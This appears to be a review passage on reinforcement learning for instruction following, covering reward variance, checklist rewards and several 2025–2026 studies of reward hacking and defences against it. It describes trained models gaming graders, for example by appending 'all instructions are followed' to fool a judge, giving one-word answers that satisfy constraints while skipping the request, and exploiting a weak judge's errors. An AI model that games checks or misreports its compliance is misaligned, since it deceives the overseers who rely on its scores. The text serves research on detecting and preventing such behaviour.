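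The plain judge is the most useful control because it is the same model that graded the checklists. Its labels lowered the scores on all the tests of stated requirements, so the larger model's ability doesn't explain the gains from checklists. The programs don't fully explain the gains either, because checklists without programs still reached 73.8% on FollowBench. Fine-tuning the chatbot to copy the larger model's answers lowered its strict IFEval score to 64.1%.

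The comparison with Skywork is less controlled because the judge is almost three times Skywork's size, and grading all the responses took about four days on eight high-end processors. The paper acknowledges that small differences on IFEval are probably noise. The main results also come from one policy that could already follow instructions fairly well. When training started from the raw Qwen2.5-7B model instead, checklists raised its FollowBench score from 38.8% to 51.7%, but ordinary fine-tuning on WildChat conversations reached 55.8%.

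### Why the better test score didn't help

Skywork scored 89.9% on Chat Hard, and the checklist method scored 80.7%. A developer who relied on that test would have chosen Skywork's labels, which made the chatbot worse at following strict constraints.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, give a mathematical reason why accuracy can be a poor guide. Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, but reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are. They measure this with the reward variance, the average over the policy's own responses of

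( r(x, y) − r̄(x) )²

where r̄(x) is the policy's average reward on instruction x.

Suppose the policy writes one of two responses with equal probability, and only the first keeps to a word limit. Reward model A scores them 0.51 and 0.49, and reward model B scores them 0.9 and 0.1. Both rank the pair correctly, but the variance is 0.0001 under A and 0.16 under B. If the policy writes the first response with probability p = σ(θ) and training adjusts θ, the average reward changes at the rate

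p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are the two scores. The rate is 0.005 under A and 0.2 under B, so the policy at first improves 40 times faster under B.

Razin and colleagues prove that, for language models in general, the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount has a lower bound inversely proportional to the cube root of the variance. Dividing the variance by 1,000 makes this lower bound ten times higher. The bound also applies to the time needed to improve the true quality of the responses, however accurate the reward model is.

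They tested this by training a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, using ArmoRM's scores as the measure of true quality. Five reward models ranked pairs of Pythia's own responses correctly 59% to 66% of the time. A sixth ranked responses exactly as ArmoRM did but gave scores that were closer together, so it had 100% accuracy and low variance. Training with the sixth improved Pythia much more slowly than training with the less accurate models. After one pass through the data, the gain in quality had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on Pythia's own responses. The negative correlation is partly due to the design, since they built one of the six models to be accurate and slow. An average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation with the gain, at 0.94.

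Accuracy still matters. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the one with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest variance for every policy. Training with it increased the reward it assigned the most, but did not improve the responses the most. Which reward model worked best also depended on the policy, because a reward model can give clearly different scores to one policy's typical responses and nearly equal scores to another's. This may partly explain why the reward model with the highest RewardBench 2 score barely improved Malik and colleagues' policy. Small differences in score are not a problem for best-of-N, where a perfectly accurate reward model always picks the best response.

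The theory doesn't fully explain the Skywork result, because it covers algorithms that optimize the reward directly, whereas DPO uses only the label on each pair. Low variance is also unlikely to be Skywork's problem, since it scored the two forest sentences far apart. More likely, its widest score gaps, which decided the training pairs, often reflect wording.

The kind of pair matters too. Each training pair contained two responses to the same request from the same chatbot, and Skywork did little better than chance on such pairs in PPE. Counting how often the response Skywork labelled "chosen" met more of the user's constraints would directly test this explanation.

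### Longer training against a reward model

In the checklist experiments, the policy generated all its responses before training began. In reinforcement learning, it keeps generating new ones during training and can learn to produce responses that score well for the wrong reasons, which researchers call reward hacking.

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a 35-billion-parameter chatbot to write short stories, using a reward model trained on people's preferences between stories. Over 200 training steps the reward kept rising, but the chatbot's score on a separate writing test peaked at 58.9 and ended at 54.8. By then almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt asked for. In a second experiment, on counselling, the share of replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost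 zero to about 60%. Both habits plausibly come from a prompt-free reward, because they appeared across very different instructions.

Their remedy, Dynalize, looks for such habits during training. Every five steps, a language model reads 32 recent responses with their scores and describes a habit that the reward model seems to favour. A judge then checks every new response for the habits on the list, and the reward becomes

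r(x, y) − 0.5 × (number of listed habits in y)

With these penalties, the writing score peaked at 62.1 and ended at 60.5. Retraining the reward model on the habits did not prevent reward hacking. Baldo and colleagues argue that reward models remain useful for open-ended tasks because they can capture qualities that are hard to put in a checklist.

### Responses that praise themselves

Explicit requirements remove some of the reward model's arbitrary preferences, but a policy can still raise its score without doing what the user asked. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdvancedIF*, saw this at Meta when they trained the chatbot Llama 4 Maverick against checklists. The policy began adding statements such as "all instructions are followed" to its responses, and the judge rewarded them.

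He and colleagues responded by adding two questions to every checklist, asking whether the response is free of odd material such as long self-evaluation and whether its last sentence is complete. They report that these questions solved the problem in their experiments, though their evidence is a comparison of example responses rather than a count. They also trained a better judge. People marked responses against checklists and gave reasons, and the judge learned first to imitate those evaluations and then, through reinforcement learning, to match the verdicts. Its F1 score against human labels rose from 0.515 to 0.728, about the same as o3-mini's 0.723.

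The finished chatbot met every requirement in 58.1% of the tasks in AdvancedIF, up from 51.4%. AdvancedIF has 1,645 conversations with checklists written by experts, and many of the conversations include system prompts or earlier requests. The gain was largest for system prompts, where the score rose from 42.4% to 51.5%. On a separate test of long conversations, the score rose from 37.4% to 40.3%.

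The reward was 1 if a response met every requirement and 0 otherwise. When the researchers instead rewarded the share of requirements met, the chatbot reached only 53.6%. The test, like the stricter reward, gives credit only for meeting every requirement, so it favours that reward. Razin and colleagues' analysis shows a drawback of the stricter reward. If every response the policy writes breaks at least one requirement, they all score 0, so the reward variance is zero and the policy has nothing to learn from.

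### Meeting the constraint and skipping the request

Checking programs don't give a response a higher score for praising itself. Models also have plenty of room to improve when trained against these programs. In *VerIF* (2025), the share of IFEval instructions that two chatbots got right at least once in 64 attempts was over 20% higher than their single-attempt score. Reinforcement learning can make those occasional successes more common.

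But the programs don't check the rest of the request. In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) measured the consequences by training Qwen2.5-7B on IFTrain, a training set from *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*. The reward is 1 if a response meets every constraint and 1/256 otherwise. They used GRPO, an algorithm that samples a group of responses to each instruction and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

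The reward had reached its maximum by step 180, and the median response had shrunk from 114 words to 28.5. By step 390 the median was 18 words. One prompt asked for a chapter of an alternate history of China's 1911 revolution, with no word appearing more than four times. The policy answered "China" and received the maximum reward of 1. Another prompt asked for the number of solutions to an equation, with quotation marks nested three deep. The policy answered with a long string of rising numbers inside quotation marks and again received a reward of 1.

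For comparison, Goldstein and colleagues built LIFT-Train, whose tasks ask for a document on a given topic. Some constraints are points the document must discuss, and a language model judges whether it does. Most tasks attach each constraint to a particular section. The table shows percentage scores after 180 training steps. IFBench here is the test for chatbots.

| Test | Before training | IFTrain | LIFT-Train |
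|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 71.2 | 76.4 | 72.3 |
| IFBench | 27.0 | 43.0 | 27.8 |
| LIFT-Bench | 42.3 | 45.1 | 82.2 |
| AdvancedIF | 39.2 | 37.4 | 40.1 |
| ComplexBench | 32.4 | 31.6 | 32.7 |

Each training set mainly improved scores on the tests that resemble it. The last two rows are the fairest comparison because neither set imitates those tests, and the differences there are under 3 points. LIFT-Train's advantage in general instruction following is therefore small and could partly be chance. The difference in junk answers is much clearer. At step 390, 38% of the IFTrain policy's responses had fewer than 30 words and scored at least 0.8, while the figure for LIFT-Train was zero throughout.

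LIFT-Train's prompts also ask for longer documents, which could explain the longer responses. Training on a version in which the constraints apply to the whole response, as they do in IFTrain, partly rules this out, because response length didn't collapse there either. The judge didn't have to be very accurate for the training to work. It accepted 45 of 78 passages that people had marked as failing, but a one-word answer is presumably much easier to reject than a passage that nearly covers the required point.

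*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo et al., 2026) found the same problem across five setups with models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Training on constraints alone raised the share of IFBench instructions with all constraints met from 27.0% to 44.9%, but lowered a judge's rating of how well the responses answered the underlying request from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10.

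The effect extends beyond small experiments. In all three pairs of released OLMo 3 models compared, the version after reinforcement learning met more constraints but gave worse answers than the version before it. When DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open model, received one request alone, it gave an explanation that the judges rated 9.33. When the request also required exactly five numbers, the model replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4." The judges rated that reply 2.00, although it met the constraint.

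Some loss of quality is unavoidable, because a difficult constraint leaves less freedom to answer well. To limit the rest, Yoon and colleagues add a measure of how natural the response would be if the user had never mentioned the constraints. Let ℓ be the average log-probability per token that the starting model gives the response when it reads only the basic request. Before training, they compute two reference values. ℓ₀ comes from a response the starting model wrote with the constraints, and ℓ₁ from one it wrote without them. If v is the share of constraints met and ℓ₀ is below ℓ₁, the reward is

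- v, if ℓ is below ℓ₀
- v + 0.1, if ℓ is between ℓ₀ and ℓ₁ and v is above 0
- 0, if ℓ is above ℓ₁

The method, CALIF, needs no extra judge. Results for the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, show the reason for the upper limit, which may look odd because a more natural response sounds better.

| Reward | Constraints met (%) | Answer quality (of 10) | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 22.2 | 3.98 | 485 |
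| Constraints alone | 41.4 | 2.16 | 152 |
| Constraints plus a bonus that grows with likelihood | 36.8 | 1.91 | 1,677 |
| CALIF | 28.8 | 4.01 | 550 |

When the bonus for likelihood was unlimited, the policy wrote long, repetitive text, because repeated phrases are easy to predict. CALIF avoided both failures but gave up about two thirds of the improvement in constraints met. A stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model did much worse. When Yoon and colleagues made it strong enough to preserve answer quality, the share of constraints met rose only to 23.0%.

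Across the five setups, CALIF improved on the starting model in 40 of 45 comparisons on three checklist-based tests, while training on constraints alone did so in 14. These results matter more than the quality ratings by themselves because the checklist tests reward both answering the request and meeting its requirements.

### Fooling a judge with a checklist

Adding judged requirements to the reward prevents one-word answers, but the policy can then exploit the judge's mistakes. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) studied this with medical and science questions, each with its own checklist. The checklists cover what a good answer should contain more than what a user explicitly asked for, but the grading method is the same.

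They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct against either a weak judge, GPT-4o mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models graded the same responses but played no part in training. Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the requirements the training judge had just started to mark as met, and calculated

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel judges reject / weight of all new credits

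With the weak judge, this rate rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions, while with the stronger judge it stayed between 15% and 21%. So the policy trained with the weak judge was increasingly learning to get credit it hadn't earned. A separate medical test supports this, because that policy's score peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain.

The mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. The judges accepted responses that met only part of a requirement, credited something the response only implied, or accepted a related point in place of the one the checklist named. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the other, but in almost the same proportions. Splitting compound requirements into separate questions should help with the first group.

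Policies don't exploit every weakness in a judge. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a testbed for planting known biases in a judge and watching what the policy does. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of work on unreliable rewards, reports that policies exploited six of eight planted biases, after 68 to 478 training steps. A short trial run could therefore miss the exploitation.

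*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simple defence, which is to leave a random 30% to 50% of the requirements out of the reward at each training step. All the responses to one instruction are scored on the same remaining requirements, so their scores stay comparable. A trick that satisfies one generic requirement, such as "well-organized", then earns a reward only some of the time.

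GPT-4o mini judged Qwen3-8B's responses during training, and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded responses to separate test questions. The table gives the scores Claude assigned, in percent.

| Training | Medicine, peak | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full checklist | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% left out | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
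| About 50% left out | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

On the medical questions, the training judge's score kept rising to 72%, while the stronger judge's score fell after step 240. Late responses were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists. On science questions, all late responses ran to the maximum length, the opposite of what happened with IFTrain. With each reward, the policy learned to produce flaws that the reward did not penalise.

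Dropout slows this decline but doesn't stop it, and the science score still fell by more than 16 points from its peak. Peak scores hardly differ between conditions, so a developer who can check progress with a stronger judge would get most of dropout's benefit by stopping training early. Each condition was trained only once.

Checklists often contain the same requirement in different words, which makes random removal less effective. If a requirement appears three times and each copy has a 50% chance of removal, all three disappear only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried removing similar requirements together, which raised the stronger judge's scores further in both subjects. Giving extra weight to the requirements that best separated the responses had the opposite effect. On medical questions it scored 27.0%, lower than the full checklist, possibly because it gave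 the most weight to requirements that the policy was already learning to game.

None of these methods helps when the checklist leaves out something important. With the stronger judge, Mahmoud and colleagues found that judges using the checklist preferred the trained policy's responses, while judges without one preferred the original chatbot's. *Checking the Checkers* reports that the judges without a checklist preferred the original on 78.4% of prompts. The trained policy had become more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. The checklists mostly rewarded responses for including particular points, so longer answers could include more of them, and few requirements penalized the padding or errors that came with the extra length.
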